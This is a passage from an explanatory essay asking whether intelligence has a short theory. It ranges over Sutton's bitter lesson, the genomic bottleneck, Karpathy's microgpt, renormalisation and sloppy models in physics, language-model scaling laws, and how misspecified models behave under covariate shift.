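Another participant, who had shared Kosoy's view until reading Ngo's essay, argued against it with an example from computer science. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.8 steps. It handles each two-by-two block with seven multiplications instead of eight, but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. Later methods take about n^2.4 steps and are far more complicated. The problem fits in one sentence and evolution had no part in it, yet its solutions get longer as they get better, and the same could be true of intelligence.

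Kosoy answered that mathematicians could still have a short theory of the problem. They might find a method and prove that it is the best possible, or they might prove that improvements continue forever but become increasingly hard to find. A short theory of intelligence could likewise define intelligence and predict how much of it a program of a given length and speed can have, while implying that the best minds are long programs.

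### What language is like

Language is a good test case, since people have been looking for its rules for centuries. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira contrasted physics, where formulas like f = ma explain so much, with the sciences that study people. They noted that one informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages, and advised their colleagues to stop trying to write elegant theories and to use more data.

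Halevy and colleagues' main evidence was machine translation. Early programs relied on elaborate rules relating the sentence patterns of one language to those of another. By 2009, the successful ones consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases with their possible translations. Programmers added a general rule only where it did better than memorising, as it did for dates and numbers. Halevy and colleagues also describe a program that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the gap with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions. They suggest that people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples cover nearly everything that matters.

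Neural networks have since replaced the phrase tables, so memorising phrases wasn't the best approach in the long run. But the networks have enormous numbers of learned parameters, and nobody has replaced them with a short grammar. Halevy and colleagues' view that language has no short set of rules looks right so far.

Their evidence is weaker when applied to intelligence in general. A program that counts phrases is short even if the table it fills is enormous, so the table's length reflects what the program learned. English is also the product of one particular history, so Kosoy could reasonably treat it as another example like the coastline.

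### Brains that fit the world directly

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, make a similar case about the brain. They think it learns by *direct fit*, adjusting a vast number of connections until its responses suit the situations it meets, without working out the rules behind them. A cubic millimetre of cortex alone contains roughly 50,000 neurons with about 6,000 adjustable connections each, or about 300 million connections.

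A learner of this kind relies on *interpolation*: it predicts new cases that lie among those it has already seen. Hasson and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial neural network that had about 180,600 adjustable connections. They trained it on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5, and tested it on new points between −15 and 15. The network predicted as well as the true formula, which has one free parameter, inside the training range but failed outside it.

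Hasson and colleagues then changed the data so that the points followed the sine wave only between −5 and 5 and varied arbitrarily elsewhere. After training on 30,000 points from the whole range, the same network predicted new points accurately throughout. The sine formula would have been useless outside the middle section. They think most of the world is more like these data than like a sine wave. If so, a brain with wide enough experience hardly ever needs to extrapolate, because almost everything it meets resembles something it has met before.

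Hasson and colleagues use FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters, as their real-world example. It learned from 200 million photographs of 8 million people, and it can recognise people who weren't in those photographs. The researchers expect a version trained only on Western faces to do badly with East Asian ones, as many Western people do. They take this as a sign that human skill with faces comes from the faces we happen to see, and that the brain has no general formula for a face.

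They also suspect that neuroscientists find simple codes in the brain partly because their experiments are simple. If an experimenter varies only the angle of a line on a screen, any regular response from a neuron will look like a code for angles.

The demonstrations show that direct fit can work, but it's less clear that people rely on it for everything. Someone who saw only the middle of the sine wave would probably continue it correctly, and physicists routinely extrapolate. Hasson and colleagues concede that current direct-fit models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks.

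They don't really side with Minsky either. They note that artificial networks generally have no counterpart to specialised structures such as the hippocampus and the thalamus. These networks can still recognise faces very well, so at least some abilities don't need all of the brain's variety. They even call these huge models "simple and parsimonious", because the same kind of fitting process can learn so many different things. On their account, it is the contents of a mind that have no short summary.

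### No theory, or no useful theory

Ngo's scepticism had limits. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Daniel Filan asked him why anyone should treat intelligence as something a system can have more or less of. Ngo replied that one could hope for a more precise theory. People harnessed energy on a huge scale in the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it, and the concepts of information and computation also became precise later. He put more weight on the observation that bigger and faster brains are better at many things. His hope is compatible with what he wrote in 2018. A precise concept of energy lets an engineer compare a horse with a steam engine without describing how a horse works.

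People who call intelligence too complicated for theory may mean that no short theory exists, or that one could exist but would be of little practical use. *Something like realism about rationality* tentatively attributes the first view to Ngo and the second to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

Shah argues that how far engineers can build on a theory depends on how precise it is. A programmer who adds two numbers doesn't have to think about circuits, because the circuits behave almost exactly as the theory of logic gates predicts. This reliability lets people stack layers until they have a search engine. With a less precise theory, they can safely reason only one layer up. For example, the theory of evolution is good enough to predict that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Shah expects theories of rationality to remain imprecise, and he thinks real AI systems would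 sit at least two layers above them. Others in the debate pointed out that people have built successful companies and governments on very imprecise theories, but Shah counted those as only one layer up.

Evidence for one of these doubts is often poor evidence for the other. *On Building Better Mousetraps and Understanding the Human Condition* (Lin, 2015) argues that many criticisms of big data confuse "better science" with "better engineering". The success of phrase tables was an engineering result, which showed that machine translation could do without a short theory of language but not that no such theory exists. Similarly, farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone had heard of natural selection. AIXI is a short theory that nobody can run, so Shah's doubt can be right about a theory even where Ngo's is wrong.

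## The view that the recipe is short and the result is long

Some researchers agree with Minsky that a finished mind contains a vast amount of varied material, but they think the material comes from the world and that the procedure for acquiring it could fit on a few pages.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) bases this view on 70 years of AI research. In several fields, he writes, researchers built their knowledge of the subject into programs, which helped at first. Progress then slowed, and the breakthrough eventually came from a general method that used far more computation. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, entrants who programmed in what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that relied less on such knowledge and did more calculation. The same happened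 in chess, when Deep Blue won by massive search in 1997, and in Go 20 years later.

Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", because they reflect a world that is complex in the same way. He wants programmers to stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries, and to write only the methods, chiefly search and learning, that let a program discover such things itself.

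The history only partly fits Sutton's account. In some rough notes on Sutton's essay, Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One feature, which was critical in the second game against Kasparov, gave a rook about half the bonus for being on an open file when the pawn in its way might be able to capture an enemy pawn. DeepMind's AlphaZero fits Sutton's account better, since it started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for neural networks unless programmers build in the relevant symmetries.

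Symmetries are an odd item on Sutton's list, because physicists can often state one in a single line. The history he recounts is good evidence that writing knowledge in by hand is a poor way to build AI, but weaker evidence that the knowledge has no short description, since there may be one that no programmer has found.

### What people understand about a network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make a similar division and apply it to the brain. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of *weights*, the strengths of its connections. Researchers can explain the architecture (which units connect to which), the objective (the error that training reduces), the learning rule (how the weights change) and where the data came from. They can teach these to students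 and use them to build new systems. They can also print out every weight, but the printout doesn't explain how the network recognises a cat.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for perfect Go. Many books give advice on it, but any short list of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect general intelligence to be harder to compress than Go, because people can learn Go and much else besides. They cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and over a megabyte of information about their own language. Most of this knowledge has to be learned and can't be derived from a principle, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns.

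They also reject a popular comparison with gases. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. But the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting their state, whereas each neuron may be unique and its state may depend on events as far back as the animal's birth.

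The argument that trained networks can't be summarised rests partly on failed attempts. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not easily reduce networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. That figure reflects only the known methods, because no program can determine in general how short a description could be. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a better language for describing what networks do. Researchers have since identified some of the mechanisms inside language models, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says the field has many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

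### What the genome has room for

The genome limits how much of the recipe for a brain an animal can inherit. Nielsen's Neural Networks and Deep Learning compares 125 million bits for the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees with 70 quadrillion bits for the brain's connections. Both figures are rough. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at 125 million base pairs, which can hold two bits each, and the first figure is half that total. The second allows ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections. Large errors in these figures would not change the conclusion, because the connections would take more than ten million times as many bits as the whole human genome can hold.

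Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, reaches the same conclusion by counting only the bits needed to specify which neurons connect. Identifying one neuron among the human brain's 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 3.7 quadrillion bits, over 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. A worm's genome could list every connection among its 302 neurons, but the human genome has room only for wiring rules. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*.

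Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, so he doesn't think the rules amount to a simple, general learning method. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador also argues that evolution is a slow form of learning that has drawn on the lives of countless animals over hundreds of millions of years. If he is right, the human recipe is short compared with the brain it produces but may still contain a great deal of specific knowledge.

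Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules can specify a working network. They used a network with about 600,000 connections that recognises handwritten digits, and a second network with about 2,000 parameters that acts as its genome. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons in the large one and calculates the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, used the small one to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle. The rebuilt network identified 94% of new digits without further training, compared with about 98% after full training and 10% by guessing. In a harder test with colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome about a hundredth the size of the network gave 76%,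 compared with 89% after full training.

These results show that the number of connections can be a large overestimate of how much information a network needs. However, the 2,000 parameters aren't a readable theory of digits. They also weren't a general theory of vision, since a network that started with them learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

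The rewired ferrets are better evidence for general rules. Their auditory cortex developed a visual map, so at least part of the map's structure must have come from the signals the cortex received. One would expect this if the genome reuses one basic circuit, which Zador thinks likely because the auditory and visual cortex are wired so similarly. But the map was less orderly than a normal one, so the visual cortex may also have instructions of its own.

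### A thousand lines of code

Nielsen predicted that nobody would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence able to think at least as well as people do. Programs for training language models now provide a partial test. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a tiny language model and generates text with it in 200 lines of Python, without any outside libraries.

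The program learns to predict each letter in a file of 32,000 first names from the letters before it. It starts with 4,192 random parameters. At each step it takes one name, measures how low a probability the model assigned to each correct letter, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. After 1,000 steps, the average error falls from 3.3 to 2.37, which is like going from guessing blindly among 27 symbols to guessing among 11. The model can then make up names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

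Karpathy describes the program as the full algorithmic content of a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and everything else as "just efficiency". This is a fair description of the basic training method. About 40 of the lines do the job of PyTorch, the large software library most programmers would use, but much more slowly. Besides efficient code, though, a commercial chatbot needs trillions of words of text, and later training stages in which it learns from example conversations and from rewards. The 200 lines don't include the code for those rewards or for collecting and filtering the text.

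*nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another of Karpathy's projects, a longer and more complete program that trains a simple chatbot and provides a web page for talking to it. Renting the computers to train a model that can hold a conversation costs about $100. The program has about 8,000 lines and also relies on PyTorch. This is less code than the tens of thousands of lines that Carmack predicted for a machine with general human abilities, but the chatbot is far less capable.

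Running a trained model takes very little code. In *chat gpt 2 in c*, Carlini presents a program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The program has to load the model's weights from a separate file. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.6 billion weights, which take up around 6 gigabytes at four bytes each, about two million times the size of the program.

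Nielsen's forecast therefore still holds if taken literally, because none of these short programs produces anything close to human thought when run as written. It looks less safe as a forecast about the core method. If a much larger model trained in the same basic way ever meets his standard, whether he was right will depend on what counts towards the thousand lines, including the software libraries, data preparation and later training.

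### Has the length only moved?

A sceptic can object that these programs are short only because the information they need is elsewhere. "Read the library and remember it" is also a short instruction, but it isn't a theory of what the books contain. Legg's theorem implies that a very general predictor must be long, so a short program that becomes one has to get the extra information from its data. In animals, much of that information may have come from evolution. The objection is particularly strong for language models, because they learn from text written by intelligent people.

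Karpathy's code fixes the starting point of its random number generator, so the code and the 1,000 names it uses completely determine the trained model. The code takes roughly 80,000 bits and the names about 34,000, so together they describe the model in less than half the 268,000 bits needed to list its parameters. The names, which are data, make up nearly a third of this shorter description.

Sutton, Lillicrap and Kording would accept most of this, since they already place the complexity in the world. They can reply that the recipe still does something the data cannot do alone. A program that only stored the names could never produce a new one. The same method also works on other material, and readers have adapted Karpathy's program to write melodies and stories in emoji. Newton's law also needs masses and starting positions as data, and people still call it a compact description of how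 planets move. But it needs only a few numbers per planet, while a language model needs trillions of words.

AlphaZero is a stronger reply, because it had no human games to copy. Its learning program and the rules of Go are both short, and it generated its own training data by playing, so almost none of the length could have moved into the data. It needed an enormous amount of computation, but that isn't included in description length. In principle, its trained network therefore has a short description, though nobody can use that description to choose a move without doing the computation. But AlphaZero only had to learn a board game with exact rules, and a program can't learn facts about the physical world, such as what balloons are made of, by playing against itself.

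The objection is right that a short recipe is not a short description of the mind it produces, but that doesn't refute the claim that the learning procedure is short. It remains unclear how much of a language model's ability comes from the procedure and how much was already in the training text.

The disagreement between the three views depends on several questions that evidence can help answer. Can a theory of intelligence ignore most of the detail beneath it, as the laws of physics do and as a short theory would require? If a simple model of human behaviour is wrong, how badly does it fail in new situations, including when someone uses it to infer what people want? Can a formula with a few parameters predict people's choices as well as a network with thousands or millions? Does a preference for simple solutions help neural networks with unfamiliar cases, and do the networks that succeed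 contain general laws or a great many local rules, as Minsky's view would suggest? How small can engineers make a capable system if they remove facts it could look up? If a very small model can still reason, the long part of a mind may be mostly knowledge; otherwise, the ability to reason may itself need a long description.

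## Why simple laws work in physics, and whether the reason carries over to minds

Short theories have worked so well in physics that it is natural to hope for one about minds. Physicists have found this success puzzling. Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, called the usefulness of mathematics "something bordering on the mysterious" and saw no rational explanation for it. Newton, for example, could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, yet it later proved accurate to about one part in a million. Physicists now have several partial explanations, which can help us judge whether the success should extend to minds, because each depends on conditions that a brain or a neural network may or may not meet.

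### Symmetry, locality and low order

Most rules have no special structure, so writing one down means listing its answer for every possible input. With 261 yes-or-no inputs, that list has more entries than the universe has atoms. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that the laws of physics belong to a tiny minority of rules with much shorter descriptions, and they trace this to three properties.

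The *Hamiltonian* is a formula that gives the energy of each possible state of a system and so determines how probable each state is. The Hamiltonians in physics usually have *low polynomial order*, meaning that each term multiplies together at most two to four variables. They are *local*, because things directly affect only their immediate neighbours. They also have *symmetry*, because the same formula applies at every place and time.

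Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at n = 1,000 successive moments, and a physicist wants a formula for how probable each recording is. Without restrictions, the formula could need infinitely many numbers. If each term involves at most two readings, it needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = 501,501 numbers. If only neighbouring readings can interact, it needs about 2,000, and if the same rule also holds at every moment, it needs three. Similar restrictions leave the standard model of particle physics, which covers every known force except gravity, with 32 parameters.

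Lin and colleagues think this also helps to explain why neural networks work. A photograph comes from a chain of fairly simple physical steps, and a network with many layers can undo them one at a time. They also warn that if an observer can't see some of the variables in a simple system, the pattern in the rest is usually complicated. This matters for minds because neuroscientists never see more than a small part of a brain at work. Brains also have less locality and symmetry than a gas or a crystal. A neuron can send signals to the far side of the brain, and no two patches of cortex have exactly the same wiring.

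Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that networks succeed partly because of facts about the world, but doubt that the functions the networks compute are simple. Brightness changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges, so comparing two pixels is often enough to judge whether they belong to the same object. They argue that telling a dog from a cat, however, requires correlations among many pixels at once, and that a function that computes those is likely to be complicated. If they are right, simple physics can make the world learnable even though what a network learns has no short description.

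### How details drop out

A law can also be short because most of the underlying detail makes no difference at the scale people observe. For example, suppose two particles start at zero on a line and move at random. At each tick, one particle, the stepper, moves one place left or right with equal probability. The other, the jumper, stays where it is with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps two places left or right, also with equal probability. After one tick, the probability of being at zero is 0% for the stepper and 75% for the jumper. After 128 ticks, it is 7.04% for the stepper and 7.06% for the jumper, and their positions follow almost the same bell curve.

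*Renormalisation* explains why. Each doubling treats two ticks as one longer tick and makes the unit of distance √2 times as large, so that the typical distance per tick stays the same. The excess kurtosis, a measure of the distribution's shape that is zero for a bell curve, starts at −2 for the stepper and +1 for the jumper, and halves with each doubling. After seven doublings, or 128 ticks, it is −0.016 for the stepper and +0.008 for the jumper. Physicists call a feature that fades like this *irrelevant*. A steady drift to one side is *relevant*, because it grows by a factor of √2 with each doubling.

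The diffusion equation, which describes how ink spreads through still water, contains almost no information about how molecules collide. It has one number for the drift, one for the rate of spreading and, if particles appear or vanish, one for the rate at which they do. This independence from detail, called *universality*, holds for a wide variety of random steps, provided the steps are nearly independent of one another and very long jumps are rare enough.

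In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) calculated how much an observer could learn about the details of two such systems. In one, seven parameters set the chances that a particle stays put or hops up to three places either way. After one time step, an observer can measure all seven equally well. After several steps, the numbers in the diffusion equation are much easier to measure than anything else about the hops.

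The other system was the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Machta and colleagues gave it 13 parameters describing an outside magnetic field and the forces between nearby magnets. They imagined an observer who could see only half the magnets, then a quarter, and so on. Two combinations of the parameters, which correspond to the temperature and the field, remained easy to measure while the others became harder to measure. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, the same model also describes fluctuations in a fluid about to boil under the right pressure and in two liquids about to separate.

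### Sloppy models

Most scientific models can't be simplified this neatly, but many of them still depend on only a few combinations of their parameters. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, review these *sloppy models*. The main tool for studying them is the *Fisher information matrix*. If a model predicts readings y₁, y₂ and so on, and each reading has a random error of typical size σ, the matrix entry for parameters a and b is

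g(a, b) = (1/σ²) Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂a)(∂yᵢ/∂b)

Here ∂yᵢ/∂a is the rate at which the ith prediction changes as a changes. Each *eigenvalue* λ of the matrix belongs to one combination of parameters, which the data determine with a typical error of 1/√λ. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called *stiff*, and those with small eigenvalues are called *sloppy*.

Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances, which decay at unknown rates a and b. An instrument measures only the total remaining, y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt). The true rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2, and the instrument takes readings at times 1, 2 and 3, with errors of about 0.01. The Fisher information matrix then has eigenvalues of about 3,600 and 13. The readings determine 0.8a + 0.6b, the combination with the large eigenvalue, to within about 0.017, but they determine 0.6a − 0.8b, the combination with the small one, only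 to within about 0.28.

If both rates rise by 0.1, the reading at time 1 falls by 0.064, which is easy to notice. But if rate a falls by 0.1 and rate b rises by 0.13, every reading changes by less than 0.01. The readings therefore determine one combination of the rates well but leave each rate uncertain by about 0.2. The experimenter can still predict the total at time 2.5 to within about 0.008, because that prediction depends mostly on that combination.

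The eigenvalues of larger models tend to be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each combination of parameters matters less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Machta and colleagues show this pattern in models of diffusion, magnets, radioactive decay and cell signalling, and in a neural network. The eigenvalues in their chart span a factor of ten billion, so measuring the combination at the bottom as precisely as the one at the top would take about ten billion times as much data.

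The eigenvalues depend on the choice of units. Transtrum and colleagues note that switching one rate from hertz to kilohertz changes its row and column of the matrix by a factor of 1,000 without changing any prediction. Researchers therefore also measure how widely a model's predictions can vary in each direction, which doesn't depend on units, and they find the same pattern.

*Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains a large class of these cases by the smoothness of the predictions. Suppose that a model predicts a curve over times from −T to T, where T is less than 1, and that every curve it can produce is a sum a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … in which no coefficient is larger than 1 in size. The terms from tᴺ onwards then add up to at most Tᴺ/(1 − T). If T is 1/2, everything after the first ten terms contributes at most 0.002, so ten numbers describe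 any of the model's predictions to that accuracy, even if the model has a thousand parameters.

This explanation requires that people observe the system's collective behaviour. An experimenter who measures each parameter separately won't find a hierarchy. The explanation doesn't require a wide gap between the microscopic scale and the scale people observe. Quinn and colleagues point out that a sloppy model of a cell's chemistry stays sloppy even with all its reaction rates set to one.

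### Whether brains and networks meet the conditions

These explanations suggest that a short law is most likely when a system has many similar parts, when small disturbances have only small effects, and when people ask about totals or averages.

Brains have many parts, but as Minsky stressed, the parts aren't very similar. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) notes that modules such as the cortex and the cerebellum have their own learning rules, whereas the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a single uniform structure. An untrained transformer therefore seems more gas-like than a brain. But training makes its weights less interchangeable, so Lillicrap and Kording's objection to comparing brains with gases applies to trained networks too.

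An example from Batterman and Woodward shows why the arrangement of parts matters. If a block is made of alternating layers of two materials in equal amounts, and heat spreads 100 times as fast through one as through the other, then heat spreads along the layers about 50 times as fast as it does in the slower material, but only about twice as fast across them. The law of heat flow is still short, but the numbers in it depend on how the layers are arranged. A brain's parts are arranged far less regularly, and summarising that arrangement could take a great many numbers.

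The condition about small disturbances seems less likely to hold for minds. Moving 20 molecules in a glass of water has no visible effect, but Ganguli describes experiments in which stimulating 20 well-chosen neurons was enough to make a mouse perceive something. Artificial networks can be just as sensitive, since a change to an image that is too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers chose these disturbances carefully, so random ones may still average out. But an intelligent system has to react strongly to some small differences, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not".

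Sloppiness may carry over better. In a 2015 study, Dagmara Panas and colleagues recorded rat neurons grown in dishes over several days and fitted models to the joint activity of groups of neurons. The models' behaviour depended strongly on a few combinations of parameters and very little on the rest. The neurons associated with the sensitive parameters also had the steadiest activity. A recording from a monkey's visual cortex showed similar signs of sloppiness.

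This is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple theory of a network's overall activity, but which parameter combinations are stiff depends on what people measure. A person can answer questions about chess, balloons or their mother's birthday, and each answer may depend on a different few combinations. A mind could therefore be sloppy with respect to each question and still need a very long description to cover them all.

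### Scaling laws

Physicists' methods have had more success with learning than with the contents of a trained mind. For example, Ganguli says they may help to explain why training doesn't usually get stuck at high error. Training is like walking downhill in a landscape with billions of directions, and it gets stuck only where every direction leads up. If each direction were equally likely to go up or down, the chance that all of them led up would be about one in a billion with only 30 directions.

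The strongest evidence that learning obeys simple laws comes from language models. A model's *loss* is the average error that training reduces, as in Karpathy's microgpt. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The loss falls along a smooth curve as models get larger and train on more text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

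N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the added loss from having a limited model and limited data.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published an earlier version of this law in 2020. In their fit, the loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076) when text was plentiful, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 16% lower. They concluded that developers with ten times as much computing power should make their models about 5.5 times as large but train them on only 1.8 times as much text.

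In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and corrected this advice. They found that model size and training text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher.

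The formula is itself a little sloppy. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted it to data recovered from the charts in the DeepMind paper. Their value for B was about 2,085, five times the original, and β rose to 0.37. These changes largely cancel out, so the predicted loss for Chinchilla differs by only 2%.

Scaling laws have since helped to motivate enormous investments in computing power, energy and data. Ganguli writes that an explanation of how a language model's loss depends on the amount of data has emerged only recently. In 2026, he and three colleagues proposed one that derives the law from the statistics of natural language. He also thinks much more efficient scaling should be possible, for instance by choosing the training data more carefully. The exponents depend on the text and on how people train the model, so they are unlikely to be constants of nature.

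Almost every kind of random step leads to the same diffusion equation, but brains and transformers don't appear to share a learning curve. Ganguli estimates that people encounter about 100 million words, whereas a large language model trains on about ten trillion. In Hoffmann's formula, counting each word as one token, the penalty for limited data is about 0.1 at ten trillion words and 2.4 at 100 million. Even a model of unlimited size, if trained on 100 million words, would predict text about as well as someone guessing among 60 equally likely tokens, compared with six for one trained on ten trillion. This is a rough figure, because Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to much larger amounts of text. Still, people learn to talk and reason from those 100 million words, along with everything they see and do.

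The law also describes only an average. It can predict a model's loss before training, but not whether the model can prove a particular theorem, and it doesn't explain how the model works. Ganguli hopes that researchers will eventually describe the inside of a network through a series of approximations, from simple and rough to detailed and accurate, as physicists do with fluids. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model.

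### Do physicists choose the easy questions?

Perhaps physics looks simple because physicists study the questions that have simple answers. Physics Today's *Reasonably effective* attributes part of the success of mathematics to this kind of selection, and compares it to an archer who draws the bull's-eye around where the arrow landed. Hamming (1980), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, retells astronomer Arthur Eddington's parable about men who fish with a net and conclude from their catch that fish in the sea have a minimum size. Hamming adds that scientists also choose the mathematics. For example, they used vectors when single numbers couldn't describe forces.

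Simple laws clearly work in physics partly because people choose to study systems that have them. Every physics student learns the orbit of one planet around one star, which has an exact formula, and few spend long on three stars of similar mass, whose motion usually has none. But if the laws merely fitted cases chosen afterwards, there would be no reason to expect them to predict new measurements, as they continue to do. Linch, in *Why Reality has a Well-Known Math Bias*, similarly objects that even if science answers only a few questions, selection doesn't explain why it answers them so well. Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, argues that the methods for building simplified theories rely on real systems having regularities that make them compressible.

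Selection may matter more in the study of minds, because minds raise many different questions. A language model's average loss over billions of words follows a short formula, and so does how bright a light looks to a person. But people usually want to know something more specific, such as what a particular person or program will do in a new situation. Physics often has no short answer to specific questions either. The diffusion equation predicts how a drop of ink will spread, but not where any one molecule will be tomorrow.

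## How wrong models behave outside their data

Any short theory of intelligence would probably be wrong in some of its details, as most short theories are. How much this matters depends on how well the theory works for minds or situations unlike the ones people tested it on. Some wrong models fail just outside their data. Newton's theory of gravity is also wrong, but engineers can use it to send spacecraft to the Moon.

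### The closest line to a parabola

People often fit a model by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. With plenty of data, this amounts to choosing the parameters θ that minimise the average of

−log p(y | x, θ)

where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the model gives to the outcome y for the input x. If one setting of the parameters matches the true process, it has the lowest average. If the model is misspecified, the method still settles on whichever setting has the lowest average. The average runs over the training data, so a different set of inputs can produce a different winner.

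Steinhardt's example of a line and a parabola shows how large the difference can be. Suppose y = x² and someone fits a line to many exact readings, spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The best fit is y = x − 1/6, with a root-mean-square error (a measure of how far it typically misses) of about 0.075. If the readings lie between 1 and 2 instead, the best fit is y = 3x − 13/6, with the same error on those readings. But at x = 3, where the true value is 9, the first line gives 2.83 and the second gives 6.83.

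For both lines, the error at a distance u from the left end of the data is u² − u + 1/6. Inside the data, where u runs from 0 to 1, the error never exceeds 1/6. At u = 2 it is 2.17, and at u = 11 it is about 110.

Someone with readings only between 0 and 1 can still discover that the line is wrong by fitting a separate line to each half of the range. The lower half gives a slope of 0.5 and the upper half gives 1.5. If the relation were straight, the two slopes would differ only because of noise. This difference is a good reason not to trust the original line very far from the data, although it doesn't show which curve is right.

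Steinhardt worries most about cases where people want to learn a hidden quantity, such as a shopper's preferences, because a wrong model can predict purchases well and still get the preferences wrong.

### When only the inputs change

Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when new inputs come from a different range or in different proportions but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The parabola is one example. How much harm the shift does depends on whether the model is well specified.

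For a large set of problems with well-specified models, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary maximum likelihood finds the best predictor for the new inputs, even though it uses no data from them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the extra error from having limited data shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of training cases, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training inputs and the new ones. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The paper also proves that no other method can beat this by more than a constant factor.

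Suppose the true relation is a straight line, and an experimenter fits a line to noisy readings taken at inputs between 0 and 1. The trace is 2 for new cases from the same range and 50 for cases between 2 and 3, so the experimenter needs about 25 times as many readings to predict equally well in the higher range. If the true relation were a parabola, extra readings would not make the fitted line accurate there.

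In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed a remedy for misspecified models, which is to give each training case a weight:

w(x) = (how common x is among the new cases) / (how common x is in the training data)

Suppose the readings of the parabola run from 0 to 2. The best line is then y = 2x − 2/3, with a typical error of 0.30. If someone plans to use the line only between 1 and 2, readings below 1 get a weight of zero and the others get a weight of two. The best line becomes y = 3x − 13/6, which is still wrong, but the typical error between 1 and 2 falls to 0.075.

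The 2023 paper's guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood requires the weights to stay below some limit. This condition fails if the new cases lie between 2 and 3, because there are no readings in that range to weight. Weighting also wastes data when the model is right, and in this example it discards half the readings. It is a good way to make a wrong model fit the data most relevant to the new cases, but it can't help the model extrapolate.

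### Considering more models

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable learner would stop fitting a line to an obvious parabola, try other kinds of curve and soon settle on the quadratic.

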